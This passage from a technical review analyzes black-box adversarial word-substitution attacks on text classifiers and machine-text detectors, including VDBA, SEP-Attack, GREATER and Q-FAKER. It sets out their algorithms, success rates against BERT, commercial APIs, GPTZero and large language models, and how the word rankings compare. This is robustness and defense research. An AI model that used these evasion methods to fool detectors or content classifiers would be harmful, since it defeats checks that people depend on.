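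Yu and colleagues also pooled records by adding up the counts from BERT, ALBERT and the LSTM. This lowered ABPfree's success on MR from 68.3% to 64.7% against BERT, and from 84.6% to 69.0% against the LSTM, but raised ABPguide's success against BERT from 89.3% to 92.3%. They suspect that pooling makes it harder to identify the most critical words but gives the search more options. If so, ABPguide's success depends partly on a good supply of synonyms, not only on a precise ranking. Pooling all three models and all three datasets raised ABPguide's success on SST from 85.4% to 97.5%, although collecting those records would take about 163 million evaluations.

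Tests of two earlier attacks come closer to separating the effect of attack order from that of synonym choice. Without its learned weights, TextHacker changed 6.2% of the words in IMDB reviews instead of 3.4%. When Yu and colleagues kept the weights for picking positions but chose synonyms at random, it changed 5.3%. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from choosing the replacement, although the random version, as described, also never restores an original word, which would raise its figure. The LimeAttack test measures the effect of attack order more cleanly. When LimeAttack picked words at random, its success rate on MR fell by about nine percentage points, and Zhu and colleagues found that it also changed more words and used more queries.

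## VDBA, SEP-Attack and GREATER: importance computed on substitute models

A word scored from attack records gets the same score in every text. An attacker with a substitute model can instead score the words of each new text in context, using leave-one-out scores, gradients or Shapley values, without querying the target. The usefulness of these scores depends on how well the substitute's ranking applies to the target.

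### What has to carry over

Transferring a word ranking from a substitute to the target takes less agreement between the models than transferring a finished adversarial text. Suppose that deleting "dull", "slow" and "long" from a review lowers the substitute's confidence by 0.40, 0.20 and 0.05, and the target's by 0.12, 0.08 and 0.01. The rankings are identical, so an attacker who queries the target about each replacement starts with the word that affects it most. But if both models begin at 0.85, deleting only "dull" lowers the substitute's confidence to 0.45 and the target's to 0.73, which fools the substitute but not the target.

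*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both uses of a substitute with GREATER, a system for training detectors of machine-written text. GREATER's attack succeeded on 96.6% of texts when it ranked tokens on the substitute and then queried the detector about replacements, and on 69.1% when it ran the whole search on the substitute and sent the detector only the finished text. VDBA sends only finished texts and SEP-Attack sends a handful of them, so their results depend on both the ranking and how well the replacements transfer.

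Rankings can carry over from a substitute model to the target because models trained for the same task learn from similar texts, in which the same words appear with the same labels. They carry over less well between different architectures, since a convolutional network and a transformer may rely on different parts of a long review.

In *Q-FAKER*, Na, Choi and Lee (2025) ran TextFooler and BERT-Attack against BERT with no limit on queries, then tested the resulting texts on a convolutional network. TextFooler's texts fooled the network in 4% to 7% of cases on three datasets and 37% on a fourth. BERT-Attack's rates ranged from 4% to 49%. BERT and the network were also trained on different data, so architecture accounts for only part of the drop in success. Both attacks stop as soon as BERT errs, which leaves their texts close to BERT's decision boundary.

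Tokenisation matters when the attacker ranks tokens, which can be words or pieces of words. If one model keeps "tedious" whole and another splits it into "ted" and "ious", a score for "ious" has no counterpart in the first model. Ranking whole words avoids this mismatch because every model can process a text with a word removed. It does not remove the wider effect of tokenisation on transfer that Yuan and colleagues found.

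A word's importance is relative to the label being predicted. In "a dull thriller", a substitute that separates thrillers from comedies would rank "thriller" first, while a sentiment classifier depends on "dull".

Wang and colleagues used VDBA, their attack that starts with only the texts to be altered, to test the effect of labels and training data. They altered sentences from SST5, a set of film reviews with five sentiment labels, to attack RoBERTa models trained on four different datasets.

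| Target's training data | Task | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | sentiment | 3 | 33.8% |
| SST5 | sentiment | 5 | 45.0% |
| TREC6 | type of question | 6 | 19.4% |
| GoEmotions | sentiment | 28 | 85.7% |

Success was lowest when the target had been trained on a different task. The result for GoEmotions provides little evidence about transfer, because a very small edit can change the prediction of a model with 28 closely related labels. Wang and colleagues also link the higher rate to smaller distances between labels. For the model trained on questions, no label is correct for a film review, so success can only mean that the prediction changed.

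### How VDBA builds its substitutes

VDBA's attacker has unlabelled texts and publicly available pre-trained models, but no training data from the target. The attack works as follows:

1. It turns each text into a vector with T5, a pre-trained language model, and sorts the vectors into two clusters with the k-means algorithm.
2. It trains a classifier, a transformer with 12 layers, to tell the two clusters apart.
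3. It splits each cluster in two again and trains a new classifier for each split. The standard version has three rounds of training.
4. It runs five existing attacks on every substitute, which gives many candidates for each text.
5. It picks one candidate and sends it to the target.

Three rounds should give 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 substitutes, although Wang and colleagues report eight. With eight substitutes and five attacks, each text has up to 40 candidates.

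The method assumes that changing a text enough to move it out of a broad group will also move it out of a narrower group within it. Wang and colleagues use a picture of a corgi as an analogy. If the substitute model no longer classifies the altered picture as a dog, the target model should no longer classify it as a corgi.

This works only if the clusters follow the target's labels. K-means uses no labels, so it might sort film reviews by subject instead of sentiment. Even if the clusters follow sentiment, a neutral text can move from the positive cluster to the negative one while the target still labels it neutral. The later rounds address this problem by making more substitutes available for each text.

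To choose among the candidates, VDBA discards any that lower the substitute's confidence by less than 0.35 or whose similarity to the original is below 0.85. It then picks the candidate with the highest score:

score = 3 × (fall in the substitute's confidence) + similarity

A candidate with a fall in confidence of 0.60 and a similarity of 0.90 scores 2.70, while one with a fall of 0.50 and a similarity of 0.98 scores 2.48. Among the candidates that pass both tests, similarity can change the score by at most 0.15 and the fall in confidence by up to 1.95, so the fall nearly always determines which candidate scores higher.

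Any word ranking happens inside the five attacks: BAE, FD, HotFlip, PSO and TextBugger. HotFlip, for example, ranks words by gradient size, which the attacker can compute on a substitute. PSO searches over combinations of replacements and needs no ranking. Wang and colleagues did not test VDBA with the words in random order, so their results don't show how much the rankings contribute.

They offer a proof that adding substitutes helps, because the best substitute becomes more likely to beat any given one as the number grows. But the proof assumes that the substitutes succeed independently, although they all learn from the same texts. The attacker also can't tell which substitute is best without querying the target.

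### VDBA's results

The comparison covers eight other attacks, each limited to 35 queries per text. Besides SST5, the datasets are Emotion (Twitter messages labeled with six emotions), TREC6 and AG News.

| Dataset | Target | VDBA | Best of the eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST5 | DistilBERT | 52.1% | 46.1% |
| SST5 | RoBERTa | 45.0% | 41.5% |
| Emotion | DistilBERT | 43.2% | 40.6% |
| Emotion | RoBERTa | 42.1% | 37.7% |
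| TREC6 | DistilBERT | 42.8% | 38.8% |
| TREC6 | RoBERTa | 43.6% | 39.8% |
| AG News | DistilBERT | 46.3% | 43.7% |
| AG News | RoBERTa | 41.5% | 39.8% |

VDBA leads in every case, by 1.7 to 6.0 percentage points. The 52.08% in the abstract is the success rate, although the abstract presents it as an improvement in that rate.

The limit of 35 queries puts the other attacks at a disadvantage, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that these attacks succeed more often with more queries. Leave-one-out would use about half of the limit on a 17-word film review and could not finish ranking the words in a 43-word news item.

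Their measure of success is also generous, because it counts any change in the target's prediction, even from "positive" to "very positive" for a film review. The rates seem to cover all the test texts, including those the target misclassifies before the attack, because nearly all the figures for Emotion are exact multiples of 1/2,000 and its test set has 2,000 texts.

The next table shows how success changes with the number of training rounds, the number of attacks and the texts used to train the substitutes.

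| Version of VDBA | SST5, DistilBERT | SST5, RoBERTa | Emotion, DistilBERT | Emotion, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (3 rounds, 5 attacks, all texts) | 52.1% | 45.0% | 43.2% | 42.1% |
| 1 round | 40.9% | 32.3% | 28.6% | 30.7% |
| 2 rounds | 45.4% | 37.7% | 34.0% | 35.2% |
| 4 rounds | 64.5% | 58.4% | 61.6% | 57.9% |
| 1 attack | 31.3% | 23.7% | 31.7% | 32.3% |
| 3 attacks | 39.3% | 33.2% | 38.1% | 37.4% |
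| 7 attacks | 56.4% | 50.5% | 46.6% | 43.5% |
| 5 texts | 45.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 27.6% |
| 40 texts | 46.6% | 38.5% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| GoEmotions texts | 50.4% | 39.5% | 33.6% | 30.2% |
| Rotten Tomatoes texts | 49.8% | 40.0% | 32.5% | 31.1% |

More rounds and more attacks both raise VDBA's success rate by giving it more candidates. A fourth round adds 12 to 18 points, but average similarity falls from about 0.95 to 0.91, so part of the gain comes from larger changes to the text. Wang and colleagues call the gain from using more than five attacks negligible, although it is 4 to 5 points on SST5.

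With substitutes trained on only five texts, VDBA still succeeded on 45.3% of SST5 texts against DistilBERT, almost as many as the best query-based attack. A classifier can't learn much about sentiment from five texts labeled only with cluster numbers, so many of these successes may come from edits that would change the target's prediction wherever they fell in the sentence. On Emotion, using only five texts lowered success by about 15 points, so the additional texts were more useful there.

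Other tests suggest the same. Replacing T5 with one-hot vectors, which contain no information about meaning, lowered success by only about 1.5 points. The choice of clustering method also made little difference, though two clusters worked better than three or four. Wang and colleagues did not test random replacements at the same level of similarity, a comparison that would show how much of VDBA's success depends on its substitutes.

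The last two rows of the table cover an attacker who has a single text and collects related ones from elsewhere. On SST5, this approach came within 2 to 6 points of using all the SST5 texts. GoEmotions worked about as well as Rotten Tomatoes, and it is the better test because, unlike SST5, it doesn't consist of film reviews.

Wang and colleagues also sent VDBA's texts to three large language models, all now outdated, with a prompt that asked only for a label. They compared the results with those of CT-GAT, a 2023 attack that trains a text generator on adversarial texts made by other methods.

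| Target | SST5: CT-GAT | SST5: VDBA | Emotion: CT-GAT | Emotion: VDBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20.2% | 35.4% | 16.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 36.9% | 17.9% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2 | 27.4% | 46.0% | 24.2% | 36.4% |

The highest rate is 45.99%, for Qwen2 on SST5. These models had no special training for the two tasks, and a model that is unsure whether a review is "positive" or "very positive" may switch after any rewording. The study does not report how often the models changed their labels after a harmless edit, which would give a baseline for these figures.

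### SEP-Attack: replace too many words, then restore some

SEP-Attack uses much better substitutes. Liu and colleagues used five classifiers for each dataset: BERT, ALBERT, RoBERTa, an LSTM and a convolutional network. They attacked each one using the other four as substitutes.

They object to deletion scores for two reasons. Deleting a word changes the context of the words around it, so the fall in confidence doesn't measure the effect of that word alone. Each replacement also changes the text, so a ranking made at the start becomes outdated.

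SEP-Attack nevertheless begins by deleting words. It measures the substitutes' combined confidence in the correct label y as

δ(x) = Σ_n a_n · [M_n(x, y) − max_{z≠y} M_n(x, z)]

where M_n(x, y) is the confidence of substitute n in label y, and a_n is the substitute's weight. The bracket is the gap between the correct label and its closest rival. The importance of word w_i is

I(w_i) = −δ(x without w_i)

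With one substitute and two labels, this gives the same order as the leave-one-out score, but with more labels the order can differ. In the earlier three-label example, deleting word A left the correct label at 0.40 and its rival at 0.45, while deleting word B left them at 0.38 and 0.31. The scores are 0.05 for A and −0.07 for B, so A ranks first, as it does in TextFooler.

The attack runs with four sets of weights. To choose them, it draws many sets at random and applies a determinantal point process, a method for picking varied samples. The method favours groups of sets whose matrix of dot products has a large determinant. With two substitutes, the sets (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while the similar sets (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1) give 0.01.

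To order the words, SEP-Attack multiplies their scores by a power of ten and applies a softmax. Liu and colleagues intend the multiplication to enlarge small differences in long texts, but the formula they print shrinks them. If the scores span a range of 0.03, it multiplies them by 0.1, so the word with the highest score is only 0.3% more likely to come first than the one with the lowest. The order in long texts is therefore close to random if the attack samples from these probabilities. Another sentence in the paper suggests that it sorts the words by probability instead, in which case the multiplication has no effect on the order.

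SEP-Attack differs from earlier attacks mainly in what it does after the ranking. It goes down the list and replaces each word with the synonym that lowers δ most, continuing until the amount of change reaches 0.20, which is above the final limit of 0.15. It then tries putting back each original word in turn, keeps the restoration that leaves δ lowest, and repeats this until the text is within the limit. The limit appears to apply to the share of words changed, since one published example changes exactly three words out of 20.

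The restoration step can correct a poor ranking. In the earlier review with "dull", "tedious" and "slow", removing the top two words in the leave-one-out order left confidence at 0.75. SEP-Attack would first replace all three words, which lowers confidence to 0.35 if each replacement completely removes the word's effect. Restoring "dull" or "tedious" would raise it to 0.75, but restoring "slow" would raise it only to 0.45. The attack therefore restores "slow" and keeps the other two changes, which together flip the label. This test also uses a complete text of real words, so the objection to deletion does not apply.

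The attack repeats these steps ten times for each set of weights and collects 40 candidates. It ranks candidates higher if they still lower the substitutes' confidence after some of the replacement words are swapped for close synonyms, because a text that works only with one exact wording is less likely to transfer. It then sends the ten best to the target.

### SEP-Attack compared with earlier ensembles

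Liu and colleagues compared SEP-Attack with two methods that also use several substitute models. The first, which they call Ensemble, runs TextFooler on the combined substitutes. The second, HAWR, is a set of replacement rules that Yuan and colleagues derived by averaging each synonym's effect over a group of models. Liu and colleagues object that such rules ignore differences between texts.

The table shows success rates against BERT on 500 texts per dataset. The three transfer methods could make ten queries per text. The last column gives the best result from six query-based attacks that could make 100 queries per text.

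| Dataset | Ensemble | HAWR | SEP-Attack | Best query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 19.1% | 38.0% | 70.2% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 12.7% | 22.4% | 58.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 27.5% | 42.7% | 93.0% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 37.4% | 25.9% | 99.1% | 45.4% |

SEP-Attack also had the highest success rate on every dataset against the LSTM and the convolutional network, from 63.2% to 99.5%. Part of its lead probably comes from how much text it changes. Its 15% limit allows 32 changes in a 215-word review, and unlike TextFooler, it does not stop when its substitutes misclassify the text. The additional changes move the text well past the substitutes' decision boundaries, which helps the attack transfer.

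SEP-Attack also picks its ten texts from 40 candidates, while Liu and colleagues do not explain how Ensemble and HAWR produced several texts to submit. HAWR did worse here than in Yuan and colleagues' own tests, possibly because those tests allowed it to change up to 30% of the words.

Liu and colleagues' high accuracies on MR also raise the possibility that some test reviews were in the training data. They report 96.7% for BERT and 94.6% for the convolutional network, whereas the same kinds of model reached 90.0% and 79.9% in Hossam and colleagues' tests.

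No experiment compares SEP-Attack's ranking with a random order or with plain deletion scores. The closest evidence is a test that varies how far the attack goes past the limit before restoring words. Raising the first threshold from 0.175 to 0.200, with the final limit unchanged, increased the success rate on AG News from 50.2% to 58.8%. A further increase to 0.225 added only 0.8 points. Having more changes to choose from helps, which supports the idea that the initial order misses useful words.

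The other parts matter less. Using random weights instead of varied ones lowered the success rate on AG News by 1.5 points, and leaving out the final selection of candidates lowered it by 0.4 points. On Yelp, the size of these effects is uncertain because the full attack's success rate is 93.0% in the main results and 99.1% in this test.

Commercial services are a harder test of transfer because the attacker doesn't know which model they use. On 100 Yelp reviews, SEP-Attack's success rate was 64.1% against Alibaba Cloud and 75.3% against Google Cloud, compared with 9.8% and 18.6% for HAWR. Against three older language models (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), SEP-Attack's success rate was 64% to 73% on Yelp and 32% to 42% on AG News. Some of the information the substitutes provide about a text seems to transfer even to much larger models.

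### GREATER: a trained ranker and the queries that follow

GREATER uses the substitute's ranking more directly, and for defense. An attacker learns to disguise machine-written text as human writing, while a detector trains on the results. Both learn in the same training step, so the detector gets easy examples first and harder ones later.

The attacker ranks tokens with a substitute, RoBERTa-Large. For each token, the substitute's last layer gives a vector that represents the token in context, and a small scoring network turns this vector into an importance score. The network learns from two losses:

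L = 0.95 · L_imp + 0.05 · L_adv

L_imp is the squared difference between each token's score and the size of the substitute's gradient at that token. The gradient's size measures how strongly a small change to the token would affect the substitute's loss. L_adv is low when the detector gives a high probability to the wrong label for the altered text. L_adv is meant to correct for differences between the substitute and the detector.

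Ranking a new text needs no queries, but L_adv uses the detector's outputs during training. If the detector belonged to another company, getting those outputs would require preparation queries.

To find replacements, the attack shifts the vectors of the highest-ranked tokens in the direction that most changes the substitute's prediction. It then uses the substitute to turn the shifted vectors back into likely tokens and keeps those with the right part of speech. This step also needs no queries of the target model.

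The attack queries the detector only in its last two steps. It first replaces tokens in order of importance, with one query after each replacement, until the label changes or it has replaced 30% of the tokens. It then tries to restore each replaced token, with one query each, and keeps the restorations that leave the label wrong. If the label changes after 31 replacements, the two steps take 31 queries each, or 62 in total, which is close to the reported average of 63 queries per text.

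### What the ranking adds to GREATER's attack

Li and colleagues tested the ranking by choosing tokens at random instead, with the same method for finding replacements. The target was a detector built on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model related to BERT.

| Choice of tokens | Restores tokens | Success | Tokens changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | yes | 96.58% | 7.3% | 63 |
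| Random | yes | 75.77% | 9.5% | 53 |
| Highest scores | no | 96.58% | 11.3% | 31 |
| Random | no | 75.77% | 11.6% | 27 |

Random choice lowered success by 20.81 points, the clearest evidence from the three attacks that importance computed on a substitute model helps in attacking a different model. But the random version still succeeded on three quarters of the texts, so much of the attack's strength comes from its replacements and from being able to change up to 30% of the tokens. The random version may have used fewer queries because the texts it succeeded on were probably easier.

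Ranking words by leave-one-out on the detector, then making the same replacements, would show how much less effective the substitute's ranking is. Li and colleagues did not test this. They did test their ranking with synonyms from WordNet, which PWWS also uses. That version succeeded on 80.9% of texts with 28 queries, compared with 61.5% and 1,198 queries for PWWS. However, it changed 16.7% of the text, compared with 4.7% for PWWS, so its higher success rate doesn't mean that its ranking was better.

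The ranking seems to depend little on the choice of substitute. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa-Large, or with training data from a different collection of machine-written texts, success stayed between 95.7% and 96.6% and the share of tokens changed at 7.3%. The two substitutes have different architectures but split text into the same kinds of pieces, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of different tokenisation between substitutes. XLM-RoBERTa splits text differently from both, and the attack still worked well.

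The attack also succeeded on every text tested against GPTZero, a commercial detector, with an average of 43 queries. The version that sends only finished texts had success rates of 61.1% against Fast-DetectGPT and 65.8% against Binoculars, two detectors that work without training on labelled examples. Both rates were higher than those of the five other methods tested.

### The trained detector

GREATER's detector was much more robust after this training. The table gives average attack success rates, so lower is better. The perturbations include typing errors, paraphrases and inserted emojis, and the adversarial attacks include PWWS, TextFooler and GREATER's own attack.

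| Defence | Perturbations | Adversarial attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.8% | 66.2% | 45.2% |
| CERT-ED | 14.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| OUTFOX | 6.2% | not tested | – |
| GREATER | 1.8% | 12.4% | 5.5% |

CERT-ED trains a detector on texts with random deletions, and OUTFOX shows adversarial examples to a language model in its prompt. Li and colleagues report that GREATER has a 0.67-point advantage over the best earlier defence, but this figure compares GREATER's average over all attacks with OUTFOX's average over perturbations alone. On perturbations, the two differ by 4.4 points. CERT-ED, the best of the earlier defences tested on all attacks, is about ten points behind GREATER overall.

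TextFooler's success rate fell from 72.3% to 6.1%, and PWWS's from 61.5% to 5.9%. GREATER's own attack still succeeded on 46.1% of texts, even though the detector was trained against it.

The success rate of paraphrasing attacks fell to 3.5% after six rounds of training the attacker and detector together, compared with 34.1% when the detector trained on a fixed set of adversarial texts. Li and colleagues did not train a detector against an attacker that chose tokens at random, so it is unclear whether the token ranking contributed to this robustness.

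### Q-FAKER: a substitute without a ranking

Q-FAKER keeps the first half of the text and has GPT-2 write a new second half, guided by a substitute model. It does not rank words, and Na and colleagues state that it considers neither which words to replace nor their order.

The substitute is GPT-2 with a small classifier on top, trained for the same task as the target but on a different dataset. Before each new token, the attack makes ten small changes to GPT-2's internal state, each in the direction that increases the classifier's error. It then samples the token from a mixture of the altered and original predictions:

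p(token) ∝ p_original(token)^0.03 · p_altered(token)^0.97

The original prediction is there to keep the text fluent. The attacker sends one finished text to the target and makes no other queries.

Against BERT, Q-FAKER succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets for detecting sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. TextFooler and four other query-based attacks never exceeded 3.4% on any of the four datasets. However, they were limited to ten queries per text, which is too few to rank every word of an average text even in the dataset with the shortest texts, which average 22 words.

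Rewriting half of a text also changes its meaning more than replacing a few synonyms does. In one example, "part of enrons office of the chairman" became "part of the same enrons group", which removes the detail that might make the sentence sensitive. Four people compared original and altered texts and rated how well the meaning was preserved at about 3.8 out of 5.

The spam messages average more than 300 words, and the texts on sensitive information fewer than 30. A long message is likely to contain several signs of spam in its first half, and Q-FAKER never changes that half. A word ranking, even one from an imperfect substitute model, could help the attacker find those signs.

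## How the rankings compare in success and in queries

No published experiment compares the query-free rankings with each other, so the best available comparison is between each ranking and the query-based baseline in its own paper. In the table, P, R and S are the numbers of preparation, ranking and replacement queries from the formula in the first section. S also includes the queries for the original text and any finished texts the attacker submits.

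| Attack | Source of the ranking | P | R | S | Target and dataset | Success | Baseline in the same paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain2Attack | selector trained on another dataset | 0 | 0 | 874 | BERT, IMDB | 87.7% | TextFooler: 87.1%, 981 queries |
| Explain2Attack, follow-up | selector fitted to the target's outputs | 5,000 | 0 | 383 | WordCNN, IMDB | 99.4% | original Explain2Attack: 99.3%, 403 queries |
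| Attention scores | attention model trained on another dataset | 0 | unclear | 851 (R + S) | BERT, IMDB | 94.0% | PWWS: 97.5% |
| CRank | target's output for each word among masks | about 1 per distinct word | 0 for stored words | 43 | CNN and LSTM, IMDB | 62.8% | leave-one-out: 73.2%, 233 queries |
| Li and Yang's attack | regression on queries from earlier attacks | none extra | 0 after the first texts | 430 | BERT, IMDB | 86.2% | TextFooler: 85.0%, 1,134 queries |
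| Reused SHAP scores | target's outputs for 200 held-out reviews | not reported | 0 | not reported | BERT, IMDB | 4.3% | TextFooler: 4.3% |
| ABPguide | records of PWWS attacks on the target | 47 million | 0 | 28 | BERT, IMDB | 99.9% | PWWS: 100%, 4,681 queries |
| ABPfree | records of PWWS attacks on another model | 0 | 0 | 0 | BERT, MR | 45–48% | PWWS: 88.9%, 398 queries |
| VDBA | substitutes trained on clusters of texts | 0 | 0 | 1 | DistilBERT, SST5 | 52.1% | best of eight attacks, 35 queries allowed: 46.1% |
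| SEP-Attack | four substitute classifiers | 0 | 0 | up to 10 | BERT, MR | 70.2% | best of six attacks, 100 queries allowed: 63.1% |
| GREATER | substitute's gradients and the detector's outputs | not reported | 0 | 63 | XLM-RoBERTa detector | 96.6% | PWWS: 61.5%, 1,198 queries |

Attacks that still test replacements on the target model mostly match their baselines in success rate. CRank is the main exception, losing ten points on IMDB. ABPfree, which gets no feedback from the target, falls more than 40 points behind PWWS when its records come from another model. VDBA and SEP-Attack beat their baselines, but those baselines were limited to 35 and 100 queries.

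### Figures from different papers

The table's rows can't be used to order the methods from best to worst, because the same attack's success rate varies widely between papers. Against BERT on IMDB, TextFooler succeeded on 85% of reviews in Jin and colleagues' tests and 87% in Hossam and colleagues', but on 7% in Liu and colleagues' and 4% in Gniewkowski's. Liu and colleagues allowed only 100 queries per review, and Gniewkowski accepted only altered texts at least 95% similar to the original. These differences in success rate are far larger than any gap between two rankings in the table.

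The choice of synonyms has a similar effect. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran the same attacks with synonyms from word vectors, WordNet, and HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning. A greedy search that tests every word and replacement at each step fooled BERT on 20.6% of MR reviews with word vectors, 59.4% with WordNet and 78.6% with HowNet. Even in random order, an attack with HowNet synonyms succeeded on 48.8% of the reviews, more than twice the rate of any attack with word vectors. A paper that introduces a new ranking together with a new synonym source therefore can't show which one helped.

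The target models also differ. CRank's tests use small networks that read whole words, as do the tests in *An Attention Score Based Attacker for Black-box NLP Classifier* (2021), which selects words by self-attention. Results for BERT may not follow the same pattern.

### Ranked order against random order

Yoo and colleagues also varied only the order in which the attack replaced words. They ranked the words by deletion, masking, PWWS or gradients, or ordered them at random. Each attack went through the words in order, gave each one its most damaging permitted replacement, and stopped when the label changed. The gradient ranking needs white-box access because it uses the target model's gradients, and the query counts appear to include no queries for it.

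These are the results for BERT, with average queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Dataset and synonyms | Deletion | Masking | PWWS | Gradient | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, word vectors | 33.7% (189) | 33.2% (187) | 35.3% (259) | 33.2% (55) | 29.9% (61) |
| Yelp, HowNet | 91.9% (364) | 92.3% (344) | 95.1% (1,300) | 77.6% (189) | 72.3% (279) |
| Yelp, WordNet | 54.3% (238) | 55.3% (232) | 58.2% (395) | 53.7% (94) | 53.9% (118) |
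| MR, word vectors | 17.0% (29) | 17.8% (28) | 21.0% (41) | 19.8% (14) | 17.6% (12) |
| MR, HowNet | 53.6% (59) | 53.6% (58) | 73.6% (205) | 56.6% (46) | 48.8% (49) |
| MR, WordNet | 54.0% (40) | 55.6% (40) | 58.2% (71) | 53.4% (24) | 53.4% (24) |
| SNLI, word vectors | 18.5% (22) | 19.3% (22) | 19.8% (26) | 18.8% (5) | 18.3% (5) |
| SNLI, HowNet | 84.8% (47) | 85.1% (47) | 86.9% (116) | 68.4% (25) | 82.6% (30) |
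| SNLI, WordNet | 46.7% (30) | 47.3% (30) | 49.1% (42) | 46.9% (10) | 46.2% (11) |

Deletion and masking give nearly the same results, so it matters little which form of leave-one-out an attacker uses. Across these nine cases and six more with an LSTM, deletion beats random order by an average of 3.7 percentage points. The average lead is 9.1 points with HowNet, but only 1.4 with word vectors and 0.5 with WordNet.

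A random order is the easiest query-free ranking to make. In all 15 cases it used fewer queries per successful attack than deletion did. On MR with WordNet, it took 24 queries instead of 40, and its success rate was less than one point lower. So if a learned ranking only comes close to leave-one-out with fewer queries, that does not show that the learning helped. Most of the papers in the first table lack the random-order baseline needed to tell whether it did.

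Deletion also leaves a lot of room for improvement. On MR with HowNet, it beat random order by about five points, while PWWS beat it by 20. PWWS also measures how much damage the best replacement for each word does, so on these short reviews, knowing which words have a damaging synonym helped more than knowing which words the model relies on. ABP records this kind of information, which may help explain why its guided search does so well. In the newer tests by Belde and colleagues, Hybrid Select succeeded on 98% to 99% of IMDB reviews against GPT-2, compared with 90% for leave-one-out with the same replacement step.

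Ranking words by a substitute model's gradients may be risky, because even the target's own gradients sometimes rank words poorly. In attacks on BERT with SNLI data and HowNet synonyms, the target's gradients did 14 points worse than a random order. They often worked well in other settings, and on Yelp with word vectors they matched masking with less than a third of the queries. Yoo and colleagues found that deletion and masking did at least as well as gradients in 12 of the 15 cases.

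### Why strict limits hide the ranking

*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) repeated part of this comparison with and without limits on the replacements. The limits require a word-vector similarity of at least 0.9, a high similarity between the original and altered texts, and the same part of speech. Without them, the attack can use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours. The next table covers BERT on MR.

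| Order | With limits: success | Queries | Words changed | Without limits: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.0% | 30.2 | 11.7% | 99.8% | 147.5 | 16.4% |
| Masking | 17.8% | 30.1 | 11.8% | 99.6% | 153.8 | 16.6% |
| PWWS | 18.6% | 44.2 | 10.6% | 99.6% | 894.4 | 10.0% |
| Random | 16.8% | 12.5 | 12.9% | 99.6% | 172.8 | 20.2% |
| Repeated random replacements | 17.3% | 15.1 | 13.9% | 98.7% | 15.9 | 37.5% |

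With the limits, there are very few replacements to choose between. The average word in the vector set has 0.72 permitted neighbours, and the average among words that have any is 2.63, so only about 27% of words can be replaced. A 20-word sentence would have about 14 permitted replacements if its words were typical of the set. Leave-one-out uses 20 queries to decide which of those 14 to try first, which is more than an attacker would need to try each of them once.

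Without the limits, every order reaches nearly 100% success, because the attack can keep changing words until the label flips, but the order affects how many queries this takes. Deletion needs 147.5 queries, about 21 for ranking and the original text and about 127 for replacements. Random order needs about 172. A ranking as good as deletion's that needed no queries would save 14% compared with deletion and 26% compared with random order. On SNLI, deletion and random order need almost the same total, 85.3 and 85.9 queries, so deletion's ranking saves barely more queries than it uses.

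The order in which words are replaced can affect the success rate when the attacker has many replacements to choose from but a limit on the total change, because each poorly chosen replacement uses up some of that limit. This is probably why deletion led by so much with HowNet on long Yelp reviews.

The attack in the last row of the table uses no ranking. It replaces one word at a time with a random neighbour, keeps the change if the target's confidence falls, and goes through the text repeatedly. Without limits, it needed 15.9 queries in total, fewer than leave-one-out needs to rank the words. But it changed more than a third of the text, so many of the altered texts would not keep their original meaning. Berger and colleagues conclude that the usual tests use models that are too easily fooled and limits that are too strict.

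Ranking matters much more when the attacker cannot test the edits. DeepWordBug misspells the top-ranked words without checking each result. In the paper that introduced it, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018), misspelling random words cut a character-level network's accuracy on AG's News by 8%. Misspelling the top-ranked words cut it by 66% when words were ranked by replacing them one at a time and measuring the change in output. On the two-label Yelp dataset, the figures were 4% and 55%.

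A ranking that queries the model can still do worse than choosing words at random. DeepWordBug's "temporal head" score, which measures how the output changes as the model reads each further word from the start of the text, did so on two of the eight datasets, Yahoo! Answers and one version of Amazon's reviews.

Attackers with no access to the target depend most on a good ranking because they cannot test replacements, but they also have the least information to make one.

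### Do query-free rankings agree with leave-one-out?

A literature search found no paper that measures how closely a query-free ranking agrees with leave-one-out scores on the target. The correlations that Chrysostomou and Aletras reported are the closest evidence, but they compare models trained on different datasets, each ranking words by its own attention weights or gradients.

The number of words an attack changes is indirect evidence of how good its ranking is, since a worse order leads to more changes. On MR, Explain2Attack changed 14% to 22% more words than TextFooler, depending on the target. In Berger and colleagues' tests on the same dataset, a random order changed 10% more words than deletion with limits and 23% more without them. Explain2Attack's increases fall within or close to that range, so its ranking may be little better than chance on short reviews. But the experiments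 used different similarity limits, so this comparison is only a reason to run the missing baseline.

The attention scores in *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* gave more encouraging results, about halfway between those of a random order and PWWS on IMDB.

Anyone with a copy of the target model could easily compare a query-free ranking with the deletion ranking. Most attacks change only a few words, so the overlap among the top three or five words would be more informative than a correlation over the whole text. The agreement between deletion and masking could serve as a ceiling, because a query-free ranking doesn't need to agree with deletion more closely than masking does.

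### The possible saving

Leave-one-out ranking takes 216 queries for an average IMDB review and 21 for an MR sentence. A query-free ranking can save all of these except the query for the original text, so the possible saving grows in proportion to the text's length. The attack still has to query the model to test replacement words, and it needs more of those queries if the ranking is worse.

Suppose the attack uses S replacement queries with a leave-one-out ranking, and a query-free ranking raises this by a fraction e. The net saving for a text of n words is

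n − eS

so the new ranking reduces the total only if e is below n/S. The next table works out this threshold from average text lengths. The last column gives the actual increase for Explain2Attack.

| Attack and target | n | S | Largest affordable increase (n/S) | Explain2Attack's increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT, MR | 20 | 161 | 12% | 14% |
| TextFooler, BERT, IMDB | 215 | 765 | 28% | 14% |
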